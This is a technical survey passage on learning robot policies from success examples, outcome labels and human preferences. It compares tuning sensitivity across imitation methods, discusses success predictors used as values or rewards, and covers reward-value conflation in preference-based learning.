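- **The reward (3).** These are the conversion formula, a limit on the reward's size, and whether to use absorbing states.

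A single reward model has 14 to 16 settings, because at most two of the regularisers' own settings apply at once. RCE's classifier also needs an architecture and a learning rate, but it replaces the Q-function. A two-stage method needs settings for both the reward model and the Q-function.

People copy most of these values from published code. The four reward-learning methods in Eysenbach and colleagues' comparison all ran on DAC's code and gave the classifier only the state as input. They differed in three settings. DAC used absorbing states and a gradient penalty of 10, which discourages sharp changes in the classifier's output. VICE, ORIL and PURL used neither. DAC and VICE used a cross-entropy loss, while ORIL and PURL used positive-unlabelled losses that assume half of the agent's states are successes.

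### Half a million agents

Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated tasks, five with walking or running robots and five with a robotic hand. Each agent learned from 11 demonstrations. In the first round, they chose random values for 57 settings for each of more than 120,000 agents. They then dropped the clearly poor options and trained another 250,000 agents with 43 settings still varying. On their scale, a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1.

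In the first round, nine out of ten combinations finished at or below 0.06 on the humanoid robot. In the second, the best tenth reached at least 0.51. Many of the options dropped between rounds were unrelated to the classifier, such as the least data-efficient reinforcement learning algorithm, small Q-networks and extreme discount factors. A direct method has to get these settings right too, along with observation normalisation, which rescales each input to a standard range. Normalisation often mattered more than the reward formula or the reinforcement learning algorithm, and it helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

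Several of the classifier's settings were easy to choose. A single hidden layer was best on every task, the largest buffer of negative examples was best, and the initial scale of the last layer made little difference. The classifier barely needed regularisation on the four easiest tasks. On harder tasks, spectral normalisation, which limits how quickly the network's output can change with its input, worked best overall, but standard techniques such as dropout and weight decay came close.

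Absorbing states were crucial when episodes varied in length. Without them, the reward −log(1 − D) did much better than the other formulas on tasks where longer episodes go with better behaviour. Adding absorbing states removed this advantage, so it came largely from survival bias.

The learning rate was the hardest setting to choose because its best value depended on the regulariser. The classifier wasn't very sensitive to the learning rate when trained with a gradient penalty, dropout or spectral normalisation. With no regulariser, or with only a positive-unlabelled loss, the best rate was one millionth, at least a hundred times lower than the best rate for the reinforcement learning algorithm.

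This finding weakens the 2021 comparison. VICE, ORIL and PURL all ran without a gradient penalty, which put them in the group sensitive to the classifier's learning rate, and Eysenbach and colleagues don't report tuning that rate. They also ran PURL with a floor on the failure term of its loss, and Orsini and colleagues found that it did much better on the hand tasks without the floor. DAC had the gradient penalty, so a badly chosen learning rate is a less likely explanation for its poor results.

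Orsini and colleagues also varied whether the Q-function trains on the demonstrations as well as the agent's own steps. Adding demonstrations helped very little, and on the humanoid even one demonstrated step for every 256 of the agent's hurt performance. This seems to conflict with the idea that DAC did badly in 2021 because its Q-function wasn't trained on the success examples. But Orsini and colleagues suspect that replaying demonstrations helps mainly when rewards are sparse, and the rewards from a classifier trained on whole demonstrations are not. Success examples cover only the end of a task, so replaying them may help more.

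### Defaults that failed on human data

Two of the ten tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, used demonstrations recorded from people. Several of the best settings changed:

| Setting | Best with demonstrations from a trained agent | Best with human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Reward formula | log D − log(1 − D) | −log(1 − D) |
| Classifier's input | States and actions, on most tasks | States without actions |
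| Regulariser | Spectral normalisation among the best | Positive-unlabelled loss |

The classifier also needed fewer hidden units, a lower learning rate and more regularisation with the human data. These results cover just two tasks, but most imitation research tests only on demonstrations from trained agents, so its default settings may be wrong for the people who would use these methods.

The likely cause is that the agent couldn't match the human data exactly. People stopped when they considered the task done, but the agent's episodes always ran for 200 steps. With an ideal classifier, the log-odds reward penalises the agent without limit for visiting a state that the demonstrator never visited, while the penalty under −log(1 − D) is bounded. Success examples create a larger mismatch of the same kind, because an agent has to pass through many unsolved states to reach a solved one. The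 settings for human data may therefore be the better starting point for success examples, though Orsini and colleagues didn't test this.

The reward-learning methods that failed at hammering in 2021 had success examples from the same human recordings. In Orsini and colleagues' second round, at least one in twenty combinations of settings scored higher than the human reference on that task. Better settings may not be the only reason, since those agents had states from the whole demonstration rather than just its last 50 steps, but the result shows that a learned reward can work on this task.

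### What direct methods add

Eysenbach and colleagues built RCE from a standard reinforcement learning implementation and changed few of its settings, mainly the ten-step returns, the weight of the bonus for randomness, and the choice between the higher and the lower of the two predictions. The ten-step returns helped much more with pushing and drawer opening than with a reaching task. Other methods can use n-step returns too, and the right choice depends on the task. In Orsini and colleagues' study, n-step returns improved results on the hand tasks but worsened them on the walking and running tasks.

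RCE performed about equally well with discount factors from 0.95 to 0.998, and worse at 0.9 and 0.999. The drop at 0.9 makes sense because a success 50 steps away has a weight of only 0.5%, so the agent gets little signal early in an episode. The drop at 0.999 also makes sense because the success examples have a weight of 0.001 in the loss, a tenth of their weight at the default of 0.99.

Eysenbach and colleagues also report that RCE was fairly robust to the learning rate, batch size, activation function, initial weights and the speed at which the target network follows the main one, but they give no figures. Five kinds of regularisation, including gradient penalties and weight decay, brought only small gains, so they used none of them. Adding starting states as explicit failures made no difference to performance on hammering and reduced it on door opening. RCE needed far fewer success examples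 on some tasks than on others. Its performance with 200 examples was about the same as with 100 on a reaching task, 20 on a pushing task and one on a drawer-opening task.

SQIL has no classifier to configure, but someone has to choose its two rewards. Ablett and colleagues got better results by giving the agent's own steps a reward of −1 instead of 0. This is surprising in tasks that never end early, because the change only doubles every reward and subtracts 1, which shouldn't affect an ideal learner. It may help because an untrained network outputs values near zero, which is the lowest possible value with rewards of 0 and 1 but the middle of the range with −1 and 1. Unfamiliar states would then look better than repeated failure, so the agent would explore more.

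The number of settings can be a poor guide to how much tuning an approach needs. Penalizing values above that of success adds a weight to SQIL, but this weight hardly needs tuning, probably because the penalty is zero whenever the values stay within bounds. The auxiliary tasks need more tuning. Ablett and colleagues changed three settings between environments: how often the agent switches tasks, whether to use n-step returns, and whether to include the bonus for randomness in the targets.

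The settings that differ are fairly easy to count in their code, because DAC and SQIL share almost everything else. SQIL needs two fixed rewards, while DAC needs a classifier network, its learning rate, a gradient penalty, a conversion formula and a running estimate of the lowest reward. With auxiliary tasks, DAC also did much worse unless the classifiers for different tasks shared their first layers, although sharing layers hurt the policies and Q-functions.

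A method that avoids a classifier can still need the settings that come with one. AdRIL, the relative of SQIL that updates its rewards in rounds, needs a setting for how often to update them. This is one of the two settings that Eysenbach said RCE makes unnecessary. Swamy and colleagues tried six values, from every 1,250 steps to every 50,000, and warn that the setting requires careful tuning. They also had to sample AdRIL's data differently for each of two simulated robots.

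LAEO's policy loss includes a weight for copying the recorded actions, which Hatch and colleagues set to 0.5 without reporting tests of other values. The offline algorithm used with ORIL and PURL also has a term for copying actions, so LAEO's weight isn't an additional setting. LAEO also needs a size for its learned vectors, which was 256 in their experiments. ORIL and PURL need a reward network and a separate learning rate for it, and PURL also needs an assumed share of successes.

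The table below omits settings that all these methods share, such as the discount factor. For the four reward-learning methods, the last column is based on Orsini and colleagues' tests of the same components in their own agent.

| Method | Settings of its own | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAC | Classifier network and learning rate, gradient penalty, reward formula, absorbing states | Low for the learning rate; high for absorbing states if episode lengths vary |
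| VICE | Classifier network and learning rate, reward formula | High for the learning rate without a regulariser |
| ORIL | Classifier network and learning rate, assumed share of successes | High for the learning rate with a positive-unlabelled loss alone |
| PURL | As ORIL, plus a floor on the loss | As ORIL; the floor helps on some tasks and hurts on others |
| RCE | Length of n-step returns, weight of the bonus for randomness, higher or lower prediction | High for n-step returns; the choice of prediction mattered on one task |
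| SQIL | Two fixed rewards | −1 better than 0 for the agent's steps |
| SQIL with value penalty | As SQIL, plus the penalty's weight | None from 1 to 100 |
| AdRIL | Frequency of reward updates, sampling of the data | High for the update frequency |
| LAEO | Weight for copying actions, vector size | Not reported |

Methods with a learned reward aren't always sensitive to their settings. *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023) describes an offline method of this kind with two main settings, a scale for the reward and the share of the data used as "safe" negatives. The paper reports that performance fell only at extreme values, such as a reward scale of 2.0 instead of 1.25 in a maze task. However, the conditions were favourable, because expert trajectories made up less than 5% of the unlabelled data, so few of them could end up among the negatives.

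### Equal tuning budgets

A fair test would give a direct method and a two-stage method the same number of tuning attempts, but none of the studies discussed here does this. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) gave each of six algorithms 20 evaluations in an automated search for settings. The six included behavioural cloning, GAIL and AIRL, but no method that learns values directly from examples. The best settings showed no clear pattern across environments, so a person couldn't simply reuse them on a new task.

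*A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (Drolet, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2024) compares GAIL with five methods that learn by copying actions, on a task where two robot arms fit a part onto four pegs. Sensitivity to settings is one of its criteria, but it doesn't test direct value learning either. Orsini and colleagues' main score estimates what 13 random tries would achieve, which compares all the options on equal terms, but every option belongs to a method with a learned reward.

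RCE therefore has fewer settings, but whether it is easier to tune remains untested. Ease of tuning matters more when learning from success examples than on most benchmarks. Orsini and colleagues and *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* both used the true reward to choose settings, which someone with only 200 pictures of an open drawer doesn't have. That person would have to watch and judge each trained policy, so a method that works with its default settings is more useful to them than one that is slightly better after a long search. RCE used the same settings on six of its seven main tasks. Orsini and colleagues' best configuration also did well on all ten of their tasks, but only after they had chosen the classifier's learning rate and the observation normalisation separately for each task.

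## Success predictors in robot training: as values or as rewards

When the only data are pictures of success, such as 200 pictures of an open drawer, an algorithm has to learn from them what success looks like. Teams that train large robot policies often also have hundreds of attempts at a task, each marked as a success or a failure by a person or a simulator. That label is already a reward, so these teams don't need a classifier to supply one. But it comes only once per attempt, sometimes after thousands of steps, and doesn't show which steps helped.

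Many teams train a model to predict, partway through an attempt, whether the attempt will succeed. A direct method uses this prediction as a value, to judge which actions were good. A two-stage method uses it as a reward, which a reinforcement learning algorithm then adds up over the attempt.

### π\*0.6: steps to success as a value

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces motor commands. After pretraining it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, they improved it with the robots' own labelled attempts. The reward at step t is

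- 0 if t is the last step and the attempt succeeded,
- −C if t is the last step and the attempt failed, where C is a large constant,
- −1 at every other step.

Rewards are not discounted, so the value of a state in a successful attempt is minus the number of steps left. A separate value model, built on a pretrained vision-language network with 670 million parameters, learns to predict this number from the images and the instruction. It uses Monte Carlo estimation, with the recorded return as the target for every step. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that a Q-function trained off-policy could do better in principle, but they found their estimator simple and highly reliable.

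The value model then scores the recorded actions. An action's advantage is the reward collected over the next 50 steps, plus the predicted value at the end of those steps, minus the predicted value at the start. Suppose the model predicts 300 steps to success, and 50 steps later it predicts 220. The advantage is −50 − 220 + 300 = 30, so the robot did 30 steps better than expected. If the robot had fumbled and the later prediction were 290, the advantage would be −40.

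The policy learns by imitating both good and bad actions, with an extra line of text in its input that reads "Advantage: positive" if the action's advantage exceeds a threshold and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the robots' own attempts count as positive, and they always mark human corrections as positive. At run time, they give the policy the positive label so that it produces the kind of action that went better than expected.

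On two of the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, training on the robots' own experience more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The policy also learned to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up in 97% of attempts, after two rounds of 600 attempts each and no human corrections. These results depended heavily on how the policy used the values. Amin and colleagues also trained on the same data with two standard alternatives, one that weights the imitation loss by the advantage and one based on policy gradients, and neither improved much on the starting policy. They didn't compare any of these methods with a learned reward.

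### Better value learning on long tasks

*Learning while Deploying* (LWD; Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses outcome labels to train a value function, but with bootstrapping. LWD trains one policy on data from 16 two-armed robots. The reward is 1 when an attempt ends in success and 0 otherwise, so the Q-function estimates the probability of success, discounted if γ is below 1. LWD improves the policy by following the Q-function's gradient with respect to the action.

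To value the next state, offline methods often use expectile regression, which fits a single number that leans towards the better recorded actions. LWD instead predicts a whole distribution, showing how the Q-values of the recorded actions are spread in that state, and takes a chosen quantile of it. Wang and colleagues compared the two with everything else fixed. They also reimplemented RECAP, the training method behind π\*0.6, for their own tasks:

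| Method | How it learns values | Four restocking tasks | Four long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECAP | Monte Carlo | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| LWD, offline | Expectile | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| LWD, offline | Distribution | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| LWD, online | Expectile | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| LWD, online | Distribution | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The restocking scores are success rates. The long tasks, such as brewing tea, take three to five minutes, and their scores are averages over the steps, with half marks for minor flaws.

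Changing only the value learning raised the online score on long tasks from 0.78 to 0.91. Wang and colleagues think a single number obscures rare but repeatable successes, which a distribution preserves. That may not be the whole explanation, because the quantile averaged 0.52 in offline training, which is close to the median, and the median doesn't reflect rare successes either. The loss may matter too, since LWD's value model learns by classifying values into 201 bins, as π\*0.6's does.

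The comparison with RECAP doesn't show that bootstrapping is better than Monte Carlo estimation, because the methods also differ in their data and in how the policy uses the values. RECAP scored higher than the offline version of LWD with expectile regression on the long tasks.

LWD also illustrates the trade-off with n-step returns. In offline training on long tasks, its targets spanned ten action sequences so that the reward would spread back faster. In online training, longer targets worked less well, possibly because they often included both the policy's actions and a human's corrections.

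### eVTA0: success probability as a reward

*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* describes eVTA0, which predicts success and passes the prediction to another algorithm as a reward. Let S be 1 if an attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let p_t be the undiscounted probability of success given everything observed up to step t, under the policy that made the attempt. Two theorems justify the training method.

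**Temporal consistency.** The average of the next probability equals the current one:

E[ p_{t+1} | observations up to t ] = p_t

Suppose an arm reaching for the drawer has a 60% chance of opening it. Its grip is then equally likely to be firm, which raises the chance to 80%, or weak, which lowers it to 40%, so the average is still 60%.

Bootstrapping backwards from the label S at the last step gives exactly p_t at each step t. Each prediction is the function of the observations that minimises the squared error against the fitted prediction for the next step. That function is the average of the next prediction given the observations, which equals p_t by temporal consistency.

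The training target for step t follows directly:

- y_t = S at the last step,
- y_t = p̂(observations up to t + 1) at every other step, where p̂ comes from a slowly updated copy of the model.

The theorems assume that the model has the whole history and an ideal fit, but eVTA0 uses only five recent observations. Its developers also give failed attempts a target above 0 if they resemble successful ones, because some ran out of time when nearly finished. This may make the predictions more useful, but they no longer estimate only the probability of success.

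Monte Carlo estimation has the same ideal answer, but its targets are noisier. If the current probability is 0.5 and the next one is either 0.4 or 0.6, the bootstrapped target has a variance of 0.01, while the final label has a variance of 0.25. eVTA0's developers trained it both ways on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks:

| Measure | Bootstrapping | Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions rise along a demonstration (higher is better) | 0.84 | 0.37 |
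| Predictions fall when the demonstration runs backwards (higher is better) | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Successes rank above failures (higher is better) | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Squared error at the end of an attempt (lower is better) | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Bootstrapping leads most on measures of steady progress, but a correct success probability need not rise steadily. The chance of opening a drawer may hardly change while the arm reaches for the handle, then jump when it gets a grip. The result also isn't evidence against π\*0.6's Monte Carlo training, because π\*0.6's targets are based on the number of steps left. They already distinguish early steps from late ones, whereas a success label is the same for every step of an attempt.

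### Results in simulation and on real robots

For policy training, eVTA0 converts its prediction into a reward of p̂ − 1 at every step. Its developers compared this reward with three others, using GRPO, an algorithm that scores several attempts at a task against one another. Every version started from the same policy and had 6,400 attempts. On LIBERO's long tasks, the success rate changed as follows:

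| Reward | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| eVTA0 | +10.8 |
| The hand-written reward from π\*0.6 | +2.2 |
| 1 for success, 0 otherwise | −1.4 |
| Robometer, which learns task progress mainly from demonstrations | −13.8 |

On the other three sets of tasks, eVTA0 improved the starting policy by 13.8, 5.6 and 5.4 points. Robometer's failure is consistent with its scores on individual attempts, which stayed high after the robot had gone wrong. The experiments used one random seed, so the small differences may be due to chance. The result for π\*0.6's reward is also weak evidence about π\*0.6 itself, which uses that reward to train a value model and never gives it to GRPO.

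On a real robot arm, the developers also tested whether eVTA0 should keep learning as the policy changes. They trained one version in two rounds, each with 50 new attempts, and a fixed version once on all 100:

| Policy | Carrot from a moving conveyor | Shuttlecock onto another |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 32/50 | 30/50 |
| With fixed eVTA0 | 36/50 | 39/50 |
| With updated eVTA0 | 42/50 | 43/50 |

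Most of the improvement came in unfamiliar conditions, such as new object positions, where successes rose from 8 to 17 out of 25 for the carrot and from 9 to 16 out of 20 for the shuttlecock. The updated version succeeded six more times than the fixed one on one task and four more times on the other, which could easily be chance. The real-robot tests also didn't include a policy trained on the success labels alone, so they don't show whether the learned reward was necessary.

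### The same quantity, learned twice

Many reinforcement learning algorithms already train a value function, called a critic, alongside the policy. If the only reward is 1 for success at the end and there is no discounting, the critic's correct value is the probability of success. eVTA0 estimates the same probability, so in theory a separate model adds nothing.

eVTA0's developers tested this with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy gradient algorithm with a critic. One version of PPO received the success labels as its reward, and the other received p̂ − 1 instead. Over 1,280 attempts on one set of LIBERO tasks, the policy trained on labels struggled and eventually got worse, while the policy trained on eVTA0's reward improved steadily. eVTA0 also beat the critic on all four measures of prediction quality. The developers conclude that learning success probabilities explicitly gives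 the policy a better signal than the critic does.

However, the two predictors differed in more than their role:

- **Architecture and pretraining.** eVTA0 starts from a vision-language model with about 4 billion parameters and uses several recent images. A critic for a policy of this kind is often just a small addition to the policy's own network.
- **Data and timing.** eVTA0 had already trained on 1,600 labelled attempts from all the LIBERO tasks, in five passes, whereas PPO's critic had to learn while the policy was already relying on it. The amount of data is a less likely explanation, because only about 400 of those attempts would have come from this set of tasks if they were evenly spread.
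- **The reward itself.** Even with equally accurate predictions, p̂ − 1 gives a policy a different objective from the success label, because it penalises slow attempts.

A fairer test would pretrain the critic on the same attempts with the same network, or use eVTA0 itself as the critic and keep the success label as the reward. Nobody has run either test, but π\*0.6 comes close to the second. Its value model is also a separate, pretrained network, and it produced large improvements without serving as a reward. The benefit may therefore come from having a well-trained predictor of success, whether it is used as a value or as a reward.

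### Can a probability be a reward?

A probability of success already accounts for the future, so adding it up over an attempt counts the same future many times. Temporal consistency shows what the total is. If the predictions are correct for the current policy, their average stays at the starting probability p₀ throughout. With attempts of T steps and no discounting, the expected total of p − 1 is therefore

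−T (1 − p₀)

This is the failure probability multiplied by the length of the attempt. If all attempts have the same length, the most reliable policy has the highest total. If they don't, a quick and unreliable policy can win:

| Policy | Total of p − 1 |
|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time, takes 20 steps | 20 × (−0.1) = −2 |
| Succeeds 80% of the time, takes 5 steps | 5 × (−0.2) = −1 |
| Always fails, takes 1 step | 1 × (−1) = −1 |

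eVTA0's developers chose p − 1 over p to avoid survival bias, but subtracting 1 brings in termination bias instead.

Adding the success label as a final reward would reduce the problem. In this example, the 90% policy would score higher if success were worth more than 10. But eVTA0's developers don't describe doing this, and in the PPO test the learned reward replaced the label entirely.

The bias is probably mild on LIBERO, where a failed attempt can run on until a limit of 240 to 480 steps. Suppose that, for both policies in the example, it is clear by the usual finishing time whether an attempt has failed, and that a failed attempt then continues to step 240 with p = 0. The 90% policy's total falls to −24 and the 80% policy's to −48, so the more reliable policy scores much higher. The danger is greater when failure can end an attempt early, as with the shifted reward that Scherer and colleagues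 use.

π\*0.6's reward also trades reliability against speed, but its constant C makes the terms explicit. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, the 90% policy beats the 80% one when C is above 150, because a 10-point gain in reliability then outweighs 15 extra steps.

Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, gives feedback at every step without changing the ranking of policies. It keeps the original reward and adds the terms that AIRL tries to separate out, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ fixed and equal to zero once the attempt has ended. With γ = 1, they cancel over an attempt except for the starting state's term, so the total is

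S − Φ(s₀)

Suppose Φ is a success predictor that gives the starting state a 0.85 chance of success. The 90% policy then averages a total reward of 0.9 − 0.85 = 0.05 and the 80% policy averages −0.05, regardless of how long they take. An inaccurate Φ would change both totals by the same amount, so it could slow learning but not change which policy is best.

Before the last step, the shaped reward is p̂(s′) − p̂(s), the change in the predicted chance of success. This is also the action's one-step advantage when p̂ is used as a value. A success predictor used as a potential therefore does the same job as a critic. The two roles lead to different policies only when the algorithm sums the predictions themselves as rewards. The same confusion of values with rewards also arises with human preferences.

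Because of this cancellation, shaping changes the total reward of every attempt from the same starting state by the same amount. Algorithms that compare only these totals, as GRPO does in its simplest form, therefore learn nothing from shaping.

### Matching successful attempts

Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, keep the success label and add a learned reward to it. They train a classifier to tell the state-action pairs in successful attempts from those in failed ones, and retrain it as new attempts come in. If w⁺ and w⁻ are the densities of a pair in the two groups, the reward is

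r = outcome + λ · clip( log(w⁺/w⁻) )

Here λ is a weight, and clipping keeps the logarithm between −β and β. As with other classifiers, the odds supply the density ratio.

This classifier is a success predictor in another form. If half of all attempts succeed, but 90% of attempts with a certain grip succeed, the logarithm for that grip is log 9, or about 2.2.

Tsao and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises this reward also maximises the success label, whichever policies collected the data. The proof requires deterministic transitions, because it relies on a success from a given state and action being repeatable. When transitions are random, a robot's throw that happens to land in a bin can earn the full bonus even if the same throw would usually miss. The guarantee is also weaker than that of potential-based shaping, which preserves the ranking of all policies and holds in random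 environments too.

With the added reward, fine-tuning a 3.3-billion-parameter robot policy on four simulated tasks took about half as many steps to reach 90% success as it did with the label alone. On a real arm, the method reached over 80% success on three tasks. Training on the label alone produced no improvement on two of them, including opening a drawer.

In one test on seven simulated tasks, Tsao and colleagues came close to comparing the two roles directly. They trained the same classifier but had the policy choose the actions it scored highest, which treats the prediction as a value. This worked much less well than using the prediction as a reward, probably because the classifier predicts success under earlier policies. Choosing actions by its scores therefore gives only one step of policy improvement, the same limit that LAEO has. When the classifier supplies a reward, the algorithm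 also trains a bootstrapped Q-function for the current policy. That Q-function did worse when it learned from the success label alone, so on these tasks the learned reward and the bootstrapped value worked better together than either did alone.

Outcome labels also remove a weakness of methods such as VICE and DAC, whose classifiers treat the agent's own successes as negative examples. When Tsao and colleagues mixed successful attempts into the negative examples on one task, learning slowed, and it slowed more as the share of successes grew.

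### Imitating only the successes

The simplest way to use outcome labels is to discard the failures and train the policy to imitate what remains. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, analyses this practice, which is also common in training language models. By Bayes' rule, the new policy is

π₊(a|s) = π(a|s) · Q(s, a) / V(s)

where Q and V are undiscounted success probabilities under the old policy π. The policy therefore shifts towards actions with a higher chance of success, although nobody has trained a value or a reward.

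Suppose a robot uses two grips equally often, one that opens the drawer 90% of the time and another that opens it 30% of the time. Its overall success rate is 60%. The better grip accounts for 75% of its successes, so the new policy uses that grip 75% of the time and succeeds in 75% of attempts.

Russo proves that three quantities are equal in every state, and all three are 0.25 in this example:

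- the average advantage of the new policy's actions, divided by the old success probability, which is 0.15/0.6;
- the χ² divergence between the new policy and the old one;
- the variance of the success probability across the old policy's actions, divided by its squared mean, which is 0.3²/0.6².

The success probability from each state rises by at least this proportion, so exact success conditioning can't make a policy worse. The χ² divergence depends only on the two policies, so we can also use it to estimate the improvement before any new attempts.

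The method's weakness is that it may barely change the policy. If the two grips succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, the new policy uses the better one only 50.5% of the time. Its success rate rises from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain.

A value model can help here, because with exact advantages only the better grip would count as positive, and a policy trained like π\*0.6 would use it every time. But π\*0.6 estimates advantages from what happened over the next 50 steps. If the drawer opened or jammed within those steps, the label would mostly reflect luck, and the policy would improve about as little as it does by imitating successes.

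## Human preferences: when a learned reward is really a value

eVTA0's developers deliberately used a prediction of success as a reward. A reward model trained on human preferences can turn into a similar prediction without anyone intending it, because people judge a situation partly by what they expect to happen next.

### Fitting a reward to choices

Suppose a person watches two short clips of a robot arm and picks the better one. The standard method, which Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, assumes that people tend to choose the clip with the higher total reward. If r̂ is the reward model, the probability that the person chooses clip h over clip h′ is

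P(h over h′) = σ( Σ r̂(s_t) − Σ r̂(s′_t) ), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Each sum covers the states in one clip. If the sums are 3 and 2, the predicted probability that the person picks the first clip is 73%. Training adjusts r̂ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then maximises r̂.

The formula ignores everything after the end of a clip, but Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that people take what comes next into account. If one clip ends with the gripper around the drawer handle and the other with the gripper in mid-air, most people would choose the first, although the drawer is closed in both. The reward model can fit this choice only by assigning a reward to holding the handle.

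Their analysis uses a choice model that Marklund and Van Roy (2024) proposed in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*. It scores a clip by the rewards along the way plus the value of its final state:

r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(s_{T−1}) + V(s_T)

Here V is the person's own estimate of what will follow, which may be wrong.

### When the fitted reward equals the value

Suppose both clips in a pair show a single step from the same state s₀, one to s₁ and the other to s₁′. The person compares r(s₀) + V(s₁) with r(s₀) + V(s₁′). The r(s₀) terms cancel, so the choice depends only on V(s₁) − V(s₁′). The reward model scores the clips as r̂(s₀) + r̂(s₁) and r̂(s₀) + r̂(s₁′), which differ by r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₁′). If the model fits perfectly, this difference equals V(s₁) − V(s₁′).

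Marklund and colleagues prove that r̂ then equals V plus a constant. The theorem assumes unlimited data, choices that follow the value-based model, and a reward model that can give each state any score. The comparisons must also link every pair of states, directly or through a chain of other comparisons. With longer clips, the fitted reward is a mixture of reward and value.

They call such a mixture conflation, and define its degree β by

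c·r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + β V\*

V\* is the value under the best policy, measured as the total future reward above that policy's long-run average. The constants c > 0 and k allow for rescaling and shifting r̂, which don't change the best policy here. The degree β is above 0 and at most 1, and r̂ is purely a value when β = 1.

### A means that looks like an end

Their example has three states. In the common state, the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to move on succeeds with probability ε at each step. If it succeeds, it reaches the means, a state with a reward of −1, where it can stay or move on to the end. The end has a reward of M, and the agent always returns from there to the common state.

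If M = 100 and ε = 1/1000, a full round takes 1,002 steps on average, 1,000 of them in the common state, and earns a total reward of 99. Pursuing the end therefore earns about 0.1 per step, while staying at the means earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

Now suppose the reward model is correct except that it gives the means a score of 5. Under this model, staying at the means earns 5 per step, while a full round earns 105 over 1,002 steps, or about 0.1 per step. Reinforcement learning therefore keeps the agent at the means, where its true reward is −1 per step. A score of 5 corresponds to a conflation degree of about 6%, but any score above about 0.1, or a conflation degree of about 1.1%, would have the same effect.

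Marklund and colleagues prove two results about this example. First, if the degree of conflation always exceeds some fixed positive minimum, the policy that maximises r̂ earns −1 per step for large enough M and small enough ε. Second, if the reward model is fitted to single-step comparisons and the person's values are correct, that policy earns −1 per step for every ε between 0 and 1, as long as M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). With ε = 1/1000, this threshold is only about 1.001.

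The fitted reward for M = 100 shows why. The scores below are shifted so that the common state has 0:

| State | True reward | Reward fitted to single-step comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 98.8 |
| End | 100 | 99.9 |

These scores work well as values. An agent that looks one step ahead and chooses the action with the higher expected score leaves the common state and then moves from the means to the end, which is the best policy. If the agent instead adds up the scores as rewards, it gets 98.8 per step for staying at the means and about 0.2 for going round the loop.

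Slightly conflating reward with value is this harmful only when the most rewarding state is hard to revisit and another state with high value but low reward is easy to occupy. If the agent could leave the common state half the time, a full round would take only four steps and earn about 26 per step under the faulty reward, so a score of 5 for the means would do no harm.

The video game Montezuma's Revenge has both features. The player has to cross a ladder to get a key, and finishing the level ends the game. In a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that learns its reward from comparisons between transcripts. Getting a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute is a step towards a cure, so that step would score well, and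 the therapist could repeat it as long as the patient wasn't cured. But their theorems on the harm cover only the three-state example, and they acknowledge that real learned rewards are unlikely to fit their exact definition of conflation.

### An advantage mistaken for a reward

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reached a milder conclusion in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. They assume that people judge how good each decision was compared with the best one available. This is the optimal advantage,

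A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

which is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. A clip's score is the sum of its advantages. Knox and colleagues had proposed this model, known as the regret model, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), where it predicted real human preferences better than summed rewards did. If people choose this way, fitting the standard formula to their choices gives an estimate of A\*, even if the developers call it a reward.

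Using the exact A\* as a reward doesn't change which policies are best. The best action always earns 0 and every other action earns less, so the agent can't do better than taking the best action every time. In the three-state example, staying at the means has an advantage of −1.1 and moving on has an advantage of 0, so an agent trained with reinforcement learning would move on. Applying potential-based shaping to the true reward, with V\* as the potential, also produces A\*.

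The two models of choice are closer than these results suggest. When transitions are deterministic and there is no discounting, a clip's advantages add up to

Σ r + V\*(final state) − V\*(first state)

For two clips with the same first state, the last term cancels, so both models predict the same choices if the person's values are correct. The learned functions differ because the reward in Marklund and colleagues' analysis depends only on the state, so it can't give a low score for staying at the means and a high score for leaving.

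An estimate of A\* is less safe to use as a reward than the exact function. Preferences leave a constant undetermined, so the best action might score slightly above or below 0, which brings back survival or termination bias. Taking the highest-scoring action in each state (acting greedily) avoids this problem because the constant shifts every action's score equally.

Knox and colleagues compared the two approaches in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds, using simulated regret-based preferences. Performance differed in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those they could predict the winner from the learned scores around loops, which are paths that return to the same state:

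- **Some loop has a positive total.** Reinforcement learning never ends the episode, so acting greedily does better when the task should end.
- **Every loop has a negative total.** Reinforcement learning always ends the episode, so acting greedily does better when the task should continue.

In the opposite cases, the bias pushes reinforcement learning towards the right behaviour, and the resulting policy can beat a greedy policy based on the same faulty scores.

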